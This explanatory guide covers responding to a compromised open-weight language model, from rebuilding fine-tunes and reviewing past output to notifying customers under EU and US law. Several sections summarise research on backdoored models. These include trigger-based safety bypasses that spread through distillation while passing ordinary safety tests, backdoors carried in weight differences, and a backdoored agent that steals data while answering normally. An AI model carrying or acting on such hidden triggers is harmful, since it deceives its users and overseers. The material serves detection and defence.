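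This gives the firm good reason to believe that the intruder never altered the older revision. It does not prove that the publisher's own model was harmless, which the firm has taken on trust since adopting it. The firm takes its copy from a machine that never loaded the intruder's revision, checks every file's hash and approves that exact revision.

### The rebuild sequence

Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, also rolled xz back and began rebuilding everything it had built with the bad version, according to Watson (2024), in *Re: xz backdoor*. A company has to do the same with a model's derivatives, and it has to rebuild each parent before its children. The firm's sequence is:

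1. Put the older revision in the internal store and make every training script request it by commit hash.
2. Retrain fine-tunes A and C from it, using the original data and settings.
3. Merge the new A with the existing B, using the saved configuration file.
4. Quantise the new C and the new merge.
5. Test all five rebuilt models.
6. Release them in stages.

Before step 2, the firm checks the training data against a backup from before the exposure window, since the attacker could have altered files on an infected machine. It also removes any replies the intruder's revision generated, because a model trained on them might learn hidden behaviour. The settings the firm needs include the learning rate, the number of training steps, the chat template and the versions of the training software.

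Software developers can sometimes check a rebuild exactly. Debian's build machines may have run the compromised version of xz, so Cascadian (2024), in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*, rebuilt recent updates elsewhere and compared the results. Every package tested matched Debian's published version bit for bit.

Retraining rarely gives identical weights, even from the same data, because small differences in the order of a GPU's calculations add up. The new A also has a different parent from the old one, so its hash would differ anyway. Merging is usually more predictable, so the firm can run the merge on two clean machines and compare the hashes, which would reveal tampering on one of them.

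For step 5, the firm searches each new folder for the altered Python file, then loads the model on an isolated machine and watches for outgoing connections. It repeats the quality tests the old models had to pass. Coalition for Secure AI guidance also calls for tests of robustness and bias before a model returns to full service. None of these tests can rule out a backdoor, so the firm's confidence depends mainly on knowing which parent model and data went into each new model.

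B needs no retraining and can return to service first. The firm gives the rebuilt models to two customers, then ten, then all 40, and keeps the fixed reply templates ready in case it has to stop again. If a fault spoiled 5% of replies, there would be a 95% chance of at least one bad reply in the first 60.

Preparing clean equipment can take longer than the rebuild itself. Progress Linux, a small distribution, locked down its systems the day after the xz backdoor became public. Although an audit that day found no sign of compromise, the project still wiped servers and generated new keys on a machine with no network connection. According to its log, it reached the rebuild of its stable packages on 8 April 2024, ten days after the disclosure.

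### When the data or settings are gone

Losing the settings is usually just a nuisance, because engineers can try several combinations until the model reaches its old test scores. Five trial runs of a small fine-tune like C would take only 60 GPU-hours. Losing the training data is more serious. Companies often delete it to protect privacy, and *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives missing data as one reason retraining is often impractical.

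Sometimes a company has kept the inputs but not the correct answers. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on phones, where an adapter learns one user's preferences and then the manufacturer replaces the base model. Its method uses the old personalised model to label the stored inputs, then trains a new adapter to match those predictions. For 19 people who tagged films, average accuracy after three base-model replacements was within 1.7 percentage points of the accuracy from retraining on the users' real labels.

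After a compromise, however, the old model may itself be suspect. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used backdoored teacher models that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Each student model was trained on its own answers, guided by the teacher's probabilities. When 3% of the training prompts contained the trigger, a student with 3 billion parameters answered about 67% of harmful requests that included it. Without the trigger, the student answered fewer than 5% and was safer than before training, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test.

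Ten triggered prompts were enough to spread the backdoor. The same student's rate stayed near zero for eight passes through the data, then reached 67% by the sixteenth. Transfer from a larger teacher to a smaller student needed more triggered prompts. Limiting the size of each training update delayed the effect but did not reliably prevent it.

A company may not know whether its stored inputs contain a trigger. Inputs from the exposure window are the riskiest, because an attacker who used the backdoor against the product would have left the trigger there. Leaving them out of the training data may not be enough, since Mansurov and colleagues found that a teacher's logits could pass on a backdoor without any triggered examples. A clean model for the same task would be a safer teacher. People could also label a new dataset. At one minute each, 2,000 examples would take about 33 hours.

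### Moving an adapter or a weight difference

Some engineers try to avoid retraining by moving what a fine-tune learned to a new base. Let *O* be the old base's weights, *F* the fine-tuned weights and *N* the new base's weights. The engineer subtracts the old base from the fine-tune and adds the difference to the new one:

*N* + (*F* − *O*)

To move an adapter, the engineer attaches its file to the new base. Both methods take minutes and need no training data, but the two bases must have the same arrangement of weights. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) explains that owners must otherwise retrain or discard their adapters, and proposes a way to convert them instead.

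Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested weight differences on several versions of the Llama and OLMo language models:

| Move | Test | New base alone | With the moved difference | New base fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 to 3.1 | Following instructions | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.0 to 3.1 | School mathematics | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% |
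| Llama 3.0 to 3.1 | Competition mathematics | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% |
| Late OLMo checkpoint to final one | School mathematics | 65.5% | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| Early OLMo checkpoint to final one | School mathematics | 65.5% | 19.6% | 75.5% |

The method worked well between closely related base models. When they were only distantly related, it could leave the model much worse than it would be without any fine-tuning.

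Adapters can lose quality even when they load without an error. In Chen and colleagues' study, an adapter copied to an updated base with the same structure was 7.2 points less accurate. It also wrongly answered 23% of the questions the old model had got right. *DART* (2026) copied adapters to a faster version of a video model. The best adapter kept about a third of its effect, and some gave worse results than using no adapter. Measurements of the weights had suggested that all the adapters would fit about equally well.

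Scaling can help an adapter work on a changed base model. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model further and combined the resulting change with an adapter made for the original. With both changes at full strength, the model sorted only 35.6% of documents into the right topic. Multiplying the base's change by 0.6 and the adapter by 1.9 raised this to 77.2%. Finding such multipliers takes some labelled data, and the full method uses 512 examples. A short period of further training also repairs most of the loss. After that training, a directly moved adapter scored 76.4% on the same task, compared with 76.2% for one trained from scratch.

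The firm would be moving fine-tuning differences from the intruder's revision to the older one. Lin and colleagues also tested transfer from a newer version to an older one. Llama 3.0 with the fine-tuning difference from 3.1 added matched or beat the official fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on five of six tests. If the intruder changed only a few weights, the firm's two revisions are very similar, and the moved fine-tunes would probably work well.

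Transferring a fine-tune's weight changes to the good revision might also carry over the intruder's change. Let *G* be the good revision, *V* the intruder's change to its weights and *T* the change from the firm's own training. Fine-tune A is then *G* + *V* + *T*. Subtracting the intruder's revision, *G* + *V*, from fine-tune A leaves *T*, and adding *T* to the good revision gives *G* + *T*. But if an engineer subtracts the good revision by mistake, the difference is *V* + *T*. Adding that to the good revision recreates the compromised fine-tune exactly, and adding it to any other base adds the intruder's change to that base too. The mistake is easy to make when both revisions have the same repository name.

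*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński et al., 2025) demonstrates the danger with image models. The researchers subtracted the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of a backdoored one and added the difference to a clean model. As they added more of this difference, the attack became far more successful, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

Subtraction can also repair a model. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored image models further on 2,000 triggered examples to find the change in weights associated with the trigger, then subtracted it. This removed about 99% of the backdoor's effect and kept 96% of the models' ordinary accuracy. The firm could try something similar without knowing the trigger, because it has both revisions and can calculate *V* directly, then subtract it from A.

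But the result is again *G* + *T*, and the firm cannot be sure that *T* is harmless. The training that produced *T* started from the intruder's weights, so it may have strengthened the backdoor or activated one designed to appear after fine-tuning. Since the firm still has its data, retraining is the better choice. Moving the weights makes more sense for a company that has lost its data and can restrict the model to low-risk work.

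### What the rebuild costs

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor. The original training took 64 GPU-hours for A, 200 for B and 12 for C. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, rebuilding A and C costs $228, and rebuilding all three costs $828.

The firm gains nothing by retraining B from the older revision, because B already comes from it. The firm would need the $828 option if it could not trust the older revision and had to switch to another base. It would then have to retrain B as well, because an ordinary merge works only if both parents share a base.

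Computing is a small part of the cost. Suppose staff time costs $100 an hour, checking a reply takes two minutes and the work keeps drafting off for three days:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining A and C | 76 GPU-hours × $3 | $228 |
| Preparing and running the rebuild | 24 staff hours × $100 | $2,400 |
| Reading 200 test replies from each of five models | 33 staff hours × $100 | $3,300 |
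| Keeping drafting off | 3 days × $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | | $17,928 |

Training accounts for just over 1% of the total, so the firm should pay for speed. A would take more than two and a half days on one GPU, but about eight hours on eight GPUs if the work divides evenly. The price would be the same because the number of GPU-hours doesn't change.

Rebuilding is a larger job for a company with many fine-tunes. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at four GPU-hours each would take 8,000 GPU-hours, or $24,000 at the firm's price. In their tests, starting from the old adapter could greatly shorten retraining. On one task, the adapter reached its target accuracy in 8 hours, compared with 71 hours from scratch. Adapters trained before a takeover don't need retraining if the company returns to the model revision they were made for.

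### What the model left behind

Replacing a model does not correct the work it has already done. How to check that work depends on what the model produced:

| Output | Where a bad result may remain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Released software | Review it like a stranger's code, then rebuild the releases |
| Labels | Filters and models trained on them | Label the same items with a clean model and have a person settle disagreements |
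| Decisions about people | Accounts, applications and records | Have a person decide again, starting with the most serious cases |
| Agent actions | Files, permissions, messages and payments | Read the command logs and inspect the systems the agent used |
| Embeddings | Search indexes | Compute them again from the original text |

Code reviewers should pay particular attention to new dependencies, network connections and changes to login checks. If the compromised model produced labels, the review also has to cover anything trained on them. Correcting the labels in a spam filter's training data, for example, does not change the filter until someone retrains it.

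An agent's actions are harder to check by running the model again, because the files and websites the agent saw may have changed. Investigators should work from the record of what it did and look for lasting effects, such as a new user account or a rule that forwards email. Haryati and Zychlinski showed that a backdoored agent model can steal data while answering normally, so the review should include network logs.

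An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A search index stores one for each document and finds those closest to the embedding of the user's query. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a company that switches models has to rebuild the entire index.

Returning to an earlier revision of the same model may take less work than rebuilding the whole index. The entries that revision created are still valid, so the company has to replace only those from the exposure window. This requires a record of which revision made each entry. Without one, a full rebuild is safer. The company should build the new index beside the old one, test some searches, and then switch the index and the model that processes queries at the same time.

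### The logs a review needs

A reviewer needs to know exactly what went into the model and what came out. The Coalition for Secure AI's list of useful log fields includes the time, the user, the prompt, the reply, the model version, any documents the system retrieved, any tools it called and a session number. The log should also contain the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a company adds to each conversation.

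Checking past output requires the original replies, because a model may answer differently if it is run again. If the log gives only the model's name, the company can use its servers' start times to work out which revision was running. If the company deleted the prompts and kept the replies, a reviewer can still look for suspicious links or false statements but cannot repeat the conversation.

### Comparing the suspect model with a clean one

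The firm can run the stored enquiries through the suspect model and its rebuilt version on an isolated machine, with the same instructions, documents and settings. For replies that A drafted, the firm should use the rebuilt A as the comparison, because the unmodified base model's replies would differ for harmless reasons.

Comparing new answers word by word produces many irrelevant differences. It is often better to ask how likely each model was to write the reply in the log. For a reply of *n* tokens, let *P*<sub>s</sub> be the probability the suspect model gives it and *P*<sub>c</sub> the probability the clean model gives it. A simple score is:

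(log *P*<sub>s</sub> − log *P*<sub>c</sub>) ÷ *n*

Most scores will be slightly above zero, because the suspect model wrote the replies. Reviewers should read the replies with unusually high scores. They should also score short passages separately, since one malicious link may barely affect a long reply's average score.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the internal activity of a suspect model with that of a clean one. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then rank other prompts by how much the two models still differ. The clean model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so prompts that trigger it should rank near the top.

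On eight backdoored models, the method's ranking scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Random rankings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The researchers had included a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers, and the method would be less useful without such prompts.

To review past output, the firm can check the enquiries that the compromised models answered. If the trigger never appeared in those enquiries, it did not affect the replies. The firm should train the imitating model on enquiries from before the takeover, so that this model does not learn the hidden behaviour too.

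An unknown trigger still limits the review. Reviewers do not know what a bad answer looks like, and an altered account number may be harder to notice than a strange sentence. The log may also lack the part of the input that contained the trigger, such as an attachment. If the trigger was a date, repeating the enquiry today may produce a normal answer, so the test should use the original date wherever the system gave the model one.

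If the model's publisher was malicious from the start, the company may have no clean model to compare it with. *STAR* (2026) is designed for this situation and uses only the suspect model's token probabilities. It looks for reasoning that the model would have been very unlikely to produce without the particular input it received.

### Choosing what to read

Few organisations can read everything a model wrote, so they should start where a bad answer would do the most harm. Suppose the firm's compromised models drafted 20,000 replies. Reading all of them at two minutes each would take 667 hours and cost about $67,000. The firm divides them by consequence instead:

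| Type of reply | Number | Staff read | If none shows signs of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a link or mentions payments, passwords or account changes | 400 | All | Only signs that the readers missed could remain |
| Gives other advice or instructions | 3,600 | 600 at random | 95% confidence that fewer than about 18 are bad |
| Routine | 16,000 | 300 at random | 95% confidence that fewer than about 160 are bad |

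The random samples would probably reveal a widespread fault but could easily miss a targeted attack. If only one routine reply were malicious, a sample of 300 would have about a 2% chance of including it. Staff therefore also read the 200 replies with the highest comparison scores among those remaining. The whole review covers 1,500 replies and costs about $5,000.

The readers find nine replies with factual errors. The rebuilt models make similar mistakes on the same enquiries, so the firm concludes that these are probably ordinary errors. Three of the nine replies had gone to customers and now need correcting. The readers found no sign of a backdoor, but the firm records the question as open.

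## Notifying customers, suppliers and authorities

The example firm has switched off its own copies of the compromised models, but 15 of its 40 customers run the drafting software on their own machines. Only those customers can shut it down on those machines, and they have no reason to until the firm warns them. The other 25 use the hosted service and have nothing to delete, but an attacker may have read their messages.

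### Who needs to know what

Customers of a hosted service need to know when the compromised model was running, what data the attacker could have reached and which of the model's answers to check. Customers who hold the weights also need a way to identify the compromised files. They have to review the model's past output themselves, because the supplier has no record of it. Customers who have passed on the model or a derivative must warn the recipients.

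The publisher needs the commit hash, the hashes of the altered files and the address the malware contacted. If an intruder may control the publisher's account, the firm should give these details by phone.

The hub needs the same details because it can remove the files and investigate the account. It's also worth telling the company whose servers the attacker rents, because shutting down the attacker's machine can protect victims nobody has identified. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes reporting the model to Amazon's cloud service as well as to Hugging Face, because the malware connected to a machine hosted by Amazon.

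Other users of the model are the hardest to reach. The firm can post a warning on the model's discussion page, but an intruder who controls the repository could hide it. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests submitting incidents to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A submission helps defenders learn how the attack worked but does not alert anyone who has the model's files.

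In the Coalition's sample division of work, communications staff write to outsiders, legal staff are accountable for the message and AI engineers are only kept informed. For a compromised model, an engineer should check every notice before it goes out, because a search for a hash with one wrong character won't find the model.

### What hubs and registries tell past downloaders

There is no public evidence that Hugging Face contacts people who have already downloaded a malicious model, so an organisation should assume that it won't. Anyone can download most public models without logging in, so the hub often has no address to write to. Users of gated models, however, share their contact details with the publisher before downloading. The publisher can then email them, but so can an intruder who has taken over the publisher's account.

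Hugging Face labels and removes malicious models. CNCF's *nullifAI* records that it removed two within 24 hours of a report in February 2025. A label alone may leave the files available. *Malicious ML Model Report* describes a model that anyone could still open after the hub had flagged it as unsafe. The fake Qwen2 model was downloaded 108 times during its three days on the site, before it was removed.

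Package registries don't usually know who installed a package either, but their users have tools that check their packages against public records. OSV's *Malicious code in extra-huggingface (PyPI)* (2026) is a public record of a Python package that posed as part of Hugging Face's software and gave an attacker remote access. Any scanner that reads OSV records can flag this package. GitHub's Dependabot similarly alerts a project's owners when one of the project's listed components matches a published advisory.

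The owner of a project that loads a malicious model would probably not get such an alert, because the lists these tools check rarely include models.

### What a notice should contain

Suppose the firm received the report on 10 November. In that case, the takeover happened on 26 September, and the firm first fetched the intruder's revision on 1 October. On 12 October it launched release 1.0 of the local edition of its software, a container image that includes the quantised copy of fine-tune C. All 15 local customers have this release.

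| Item | In the firm's notice | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The publisher and model, and the firm's own product name | Many customers know only the product |
| Revision | The full commit hash of the intruder's revision and of the good one | Both have the same repository name |
| Hashes | The container image and the weight file in release 1.0 | A search can then find renamed copies |
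| Exposure window | 1 October to 10 November for the hosted service; from 12 October until removal for release 1.0 | It shows which logs and replies to check |
| Affected products | Hosted drafting and release 1.0 | Customers can leave everything else running |
| Actions | What to stop, save, delete and review, in that order | Deleting first could destroy evidence |
| Unknowns | Whether the weights contain a backdoor, and whether anyone read messages | Readers may otherwise take silence as an all-clear |

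The firm has to give the 15 the hash of the quantised file they received, not the hash of the original model's weights.

Customers also need to be sure that the notice is genuine. The stealer could read the key to the firm's email service, so an attacker may have been able to send messages in the firm's name. The firm replaces that key before it writes to anyone. It also phones each of the 15 customers and posts the text of the email in its customer portal. The email contains no links or attachments.

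### Carrying the notice in VEX

A large customer may use hundreds of products and want its software to read the notices automatically. VEX, the standard for stating whether a fault affects a product, can carry most of this one. In OpenVEX, one of its formats, the statement for the local edition could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The firm's own incident number, as there is no CVE |
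| Product | Local edition 1.0, with the hash of its container image |
| Subcomponent | The upstream model, identified by repository and commit hash |
| Status | Affected |
| Action statement | Stop release 1.0, save the logs and remove it |
| Status notes | Exposure dates, and the unresolved question of a backdoor |
| Timestamp and version | When the firm issued the statement, and how often it has revised it |

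OpenVEX requires an action statement for any affected product. It has no separate field for the exposure window, so the firm puts the dates in the notes, where a person has to read them. When the rebuilt release 1.1 is ready, the firm adds a statement that marks 1.1 as "fixed" and leaves 1.0 as "affected". VEX is of little use to the 25 hosted customers because they have no file to scan.

### Legal duties in the European Union

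The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), although most of the Act applies only from December 2027. These duties extend to products already on the market (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

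A manufacturer has to report any vulnerability in its product that an attacker is actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security. Under Article 14, a severe incident includes anything capable of putting malicious code into the product or a user's systems. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if someone else built the parts, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

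A stealer in a model that a company ships to customers would clearly qualify as a severe incident. How to classify a backdoor is less clear. If nobody has reliable evidence that it has been used, it is not an actively exploited vulnerability, but the event may still be a severe incident because an intruder managed to plant it.

Software that runs on the supplier's servers is mostly outside the Act, so the firm's hosted service probably is too, but the local edition is probably covered. An engineer has found no stealer in release 1.0, but the firm built that release on an infected machine, so the intruder could have added malicious code. The firm therefore reports a severe incident.

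The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the European Commission's non-binding guidance, this is when an initial assessment gives reasonable certainty. A customer's complaint or a news story can trigger the deadlines. The firm reaches that point on 10 November, when it confirms the stealer and sees that its build machine had loaded the model. Its early warning is due on 11 November and its fuller notification on 13 November, long before it has finished rebuilding anything. If it files the fuller notification on 13 November, the final report is due by 13 December.

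According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the reporting rules, the manufacturer files a notification through a single online platform. It goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer based outside the EU notifies the CSIRT where its EU representative is located or, failing that, its importer, then its distributor, then most of its users. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, where appropriate in a machine-readable format. If it is slow to do so, the CSIRT may inform them itself. Failing to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

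Other EU laws may apply to the same incident. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. For the messages in its hosted service, the firm is probably a processor and its customers are controllers. The firm then has to tell its customers about a breach without undue delay, and each customer has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority if the breach may put people at risk. The 72 hours will usually start when the customer receives the firm's notice, so the notice should describe the kinds of data involved and roughly how many people they concern.

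NIS2 is a directive on the security of important services such as energy, health care and cloud computing. It mostly leaves out small companies, and each member state has written its own version into national law. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers banks and other financial firms.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*), but its duties start at different times. Two could concern a compromised model. Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system that breaks the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August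 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A tool that drafts replies to enquiries is unlikely to be high-risk in any case.

### Legal duties in the United States

A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the company does this under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, rather than when it discovers the incident, but it must make that decision promptly.

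If the first filing lacks some facts, the company amends it within four business days of learning them. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that companies increasingly disclose immaterial incidents under a different heading, Item 8.01. The SEC has published a joint petition to rescind Item 1.05, so a listed company should check that the item still applies.

Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report incidents to CISA under a law called CIRCIA, but the detailed rule is not yet in force. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Others may report voluntarily, and a government programme can protect what they submit from disclosure.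 Every US state also has its own data breach law.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who must receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Severe incident, or actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report a month after the second notification for an incident, or 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability | CSIRT and ENISA, and affected users |
| NIS2 | Significant incident at a covered organisation | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report a month later | National CSIRT or authority |
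| GDPR, controller | Personal data breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high |
| GDPR, processor | Personal data breach | Without undue delay | The controller |
| DORA | Major incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness; then 72 hours and one month | Financial supervisor |
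| AI Act, Article 20 | High-risk system breaks the rules | Immediately, once the duty applies | Distributors and users, and the authority if there is a risk |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases, once the duty applies | Market surveillance authority |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Listed company judges an incident material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing |
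| CIRCIA | Serious incident at critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment, once the rule applies | CISA |

A separate EU proposal would let companies file reports under several of these laws in one place, but it was still going through the legislative process when Addleshaw Goddard described it in 2026. Until it takes effect, one incident can require several reports, and the affected company should keep their dates and facts consistent. Its lawyers should check the current text of each law before an incident, because there will be no time to do so within 24 hours.

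### When no duty applies

A compromised model often triggers none of these laws. For example, if a small private company downloads a malicious revision, finds it in its internal store the next day and has good logs showing that nobody loaded it, the company has nothing it must report, because no personal data was exposed, no product contained the model and no service failed. The same is usually true if a publisher withdraws a sound model, or if a team finds a backdoor in a model it used only for internal experiments.

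A contract may entitle a customer to a warning even where the law does not require one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance that seven other countries' agencies helped release, advises organisations to make sure their AI suppliers report incidents when they discover them, and to put security requirements in contracts.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also lets anyone voluntarily report incidents, vulnerabilities and near misses to a CSIRT or ENISA, and doing so creates no new obligations for the sender. Near misses are worth reporting because another company may download the same revision and load it.

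### Early notice or more facts

Early notice matters most to people who can still prevent harm. Each day the firm waits, 15 customers keep using a model that may be backdoored, and their staff send more replies that someone will have to check. The firm has already decided that the risk justifies turning off its own service, so it would be hard to defend not warning customers who run the same model.

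Partial facts are often enough for a useful warning. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer published its warning about the fake Privacy Filter within hours of finding the malware, while the repository was still on Hugging Face's trending list. A later version extended the advice to other repositories and recorded that Hugging Face had removed the first one. People who read the first version that afternoon could avoid running the files, though anyone who had checked only for the repository it named had to check again.

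EU reporting works in the same way. TechTarget quotes the Commission's guidance as requiring manufacturers to update their notifications as their investigations advance.

The firm also has good reasons to wait. An attacker who learns that the firm has found the stealer may use the stolen keys at once or erase evidence. Forty customers are unlikely to keep a secret, so the firm should assume the attacker will see whatever it sends them. Even reports to authorities carry some risk. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that the EU's reporting platform gathers details of unfixed flaws in one place, which makes it a tempting target. In exceptional cases a CSIRT can delay passing a notification to other countries, but the manufacturer must still file on time.

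A false alarm also does damage. Customers stop work for nothing and may respond more slowly to the next warning, and a public accusation can hurt an innocent publisher.

The risk of tipping off the attacker justifies a delay of only a few hours, because that risk mostly disappears once the firm has disconnected the infected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. The firm does both on 10 November and phones its customers that evening. An early notice should ask only for steps that customers can reverse, in case the suspicion is wrong. Pausing the software is reasonable on a credible suspicion, but deleting it can wait for confirmation. The firm can share technical details privately with customers, the publisher and the authorities, and withhold them from the public until the hub has removed the files.

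### What the firm tells its 25 hosted customers

The hosted customers already know from the on-screen message that drafting is off. On 12 November, after searching its logs, the firm sends them this notice, with a list of the kinds of data in its database:

> From 1 October to 10 November, our drafting service used an AI model that an intruder had altered. Its files contained a password-stealing program, which ran on our servers and could read the password to the database that holds your messages. We have replaced that password and turned off drafting. We found no unfamiliar logins, but the database does not record who reads messages, so someone may have read yours. Please change any password or access key that appears in your messages, and check the drafted replies your staff sent during this period, starting with those that contain links, payment details or account changes. Please also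 ask your data protection adviser today whether you need to notify your authority, because you may have only 72 hours. We do not know whether the intruder also trained the model to write harmful replies when given a particular phrase, though our tests have not found this. We will write again by 19 November. To check that this message is genuine, call the number in your contract.

The next update gives the results of the firm's own review. Three drafted replies with factual errors had already gone to customers, so the firm sends each affected customer the wording of the reply and a correction.

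### What the firm tells the 15 customers who hold weights

On the phone on 10 November, the firm asks these customers to stop release 1.0 but leave it installed. The written notice follows two days later, along with the hashes:

> Please keep release 1.0 of our local edition switched off. Its AI model was made from one that an intruder had altered, and it may write harmful replies when its input contains a particular phrase. We also built this release on an infected machine. We found no password stealer in the release, but please treat the whole package as unsafe. First save the software's logs, prompts and replies from 12 October onwards. If the logs show the software contacting an address you do not recognise, disconnect the machine, delete nothing and call us. Otherwise, delete the container image and the weight file from every server, image store and backup that you can edit. You will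 need to check the replies yourselves, because we hold no copies. Tell us if you have converted the model, trained it further or given it to anyone else. Please return the removal form by 19 November. We will tell you when release 1.1 is ready. Do not install a copy from any other source.

### How the 15 confirm removal

A reply that only says "done" is weak evidence, since the person who sends it may not know about a copy on a colleague's test server. The removal form therefore asks for:

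- the name of the person who carried out the search
- the machines, image stores and backups that the search covered
- the number of copies found and deleted, with the output of the hash search
- any device or backup that the search could not reach, and when someone will check it
- any derivative of the model, and who has it

The firm asks customers to compute the hashes with the standard tool on their own system instead of sending them a search program, because customers have good reason not to run new software from a company that has just been compromised.

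The local edition contacts an update server whenever it starts, so the firm can also check the server's log to see which customers still run release 1.0. Customers whose machines have no internet access will not appear in the log, and for them the firm has only the form.

Twelve customers return the form on time. One confirms full removal, but the update log shows release 1.0 starting there the next morning because an engineer had restored a server from an old backup. The customer deletes it again and adds the image's hash to its list of blocked software. Another customer reports that it trained an adapter on top of the model. Because the model's weights are suspect, the firm advises the customer to retire the adapter and train a new one on release 1.1.

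Two more customers reply after a second phone call, but the last one does not answer. Ending that customer's licence would not stop software already installed, so the firm writes to the customer's director by post and keeps trying to make contact. In its final report to the CSIRT, the firm states that 14 of the 15 customers have confirmed removal and that one copy may still be running.
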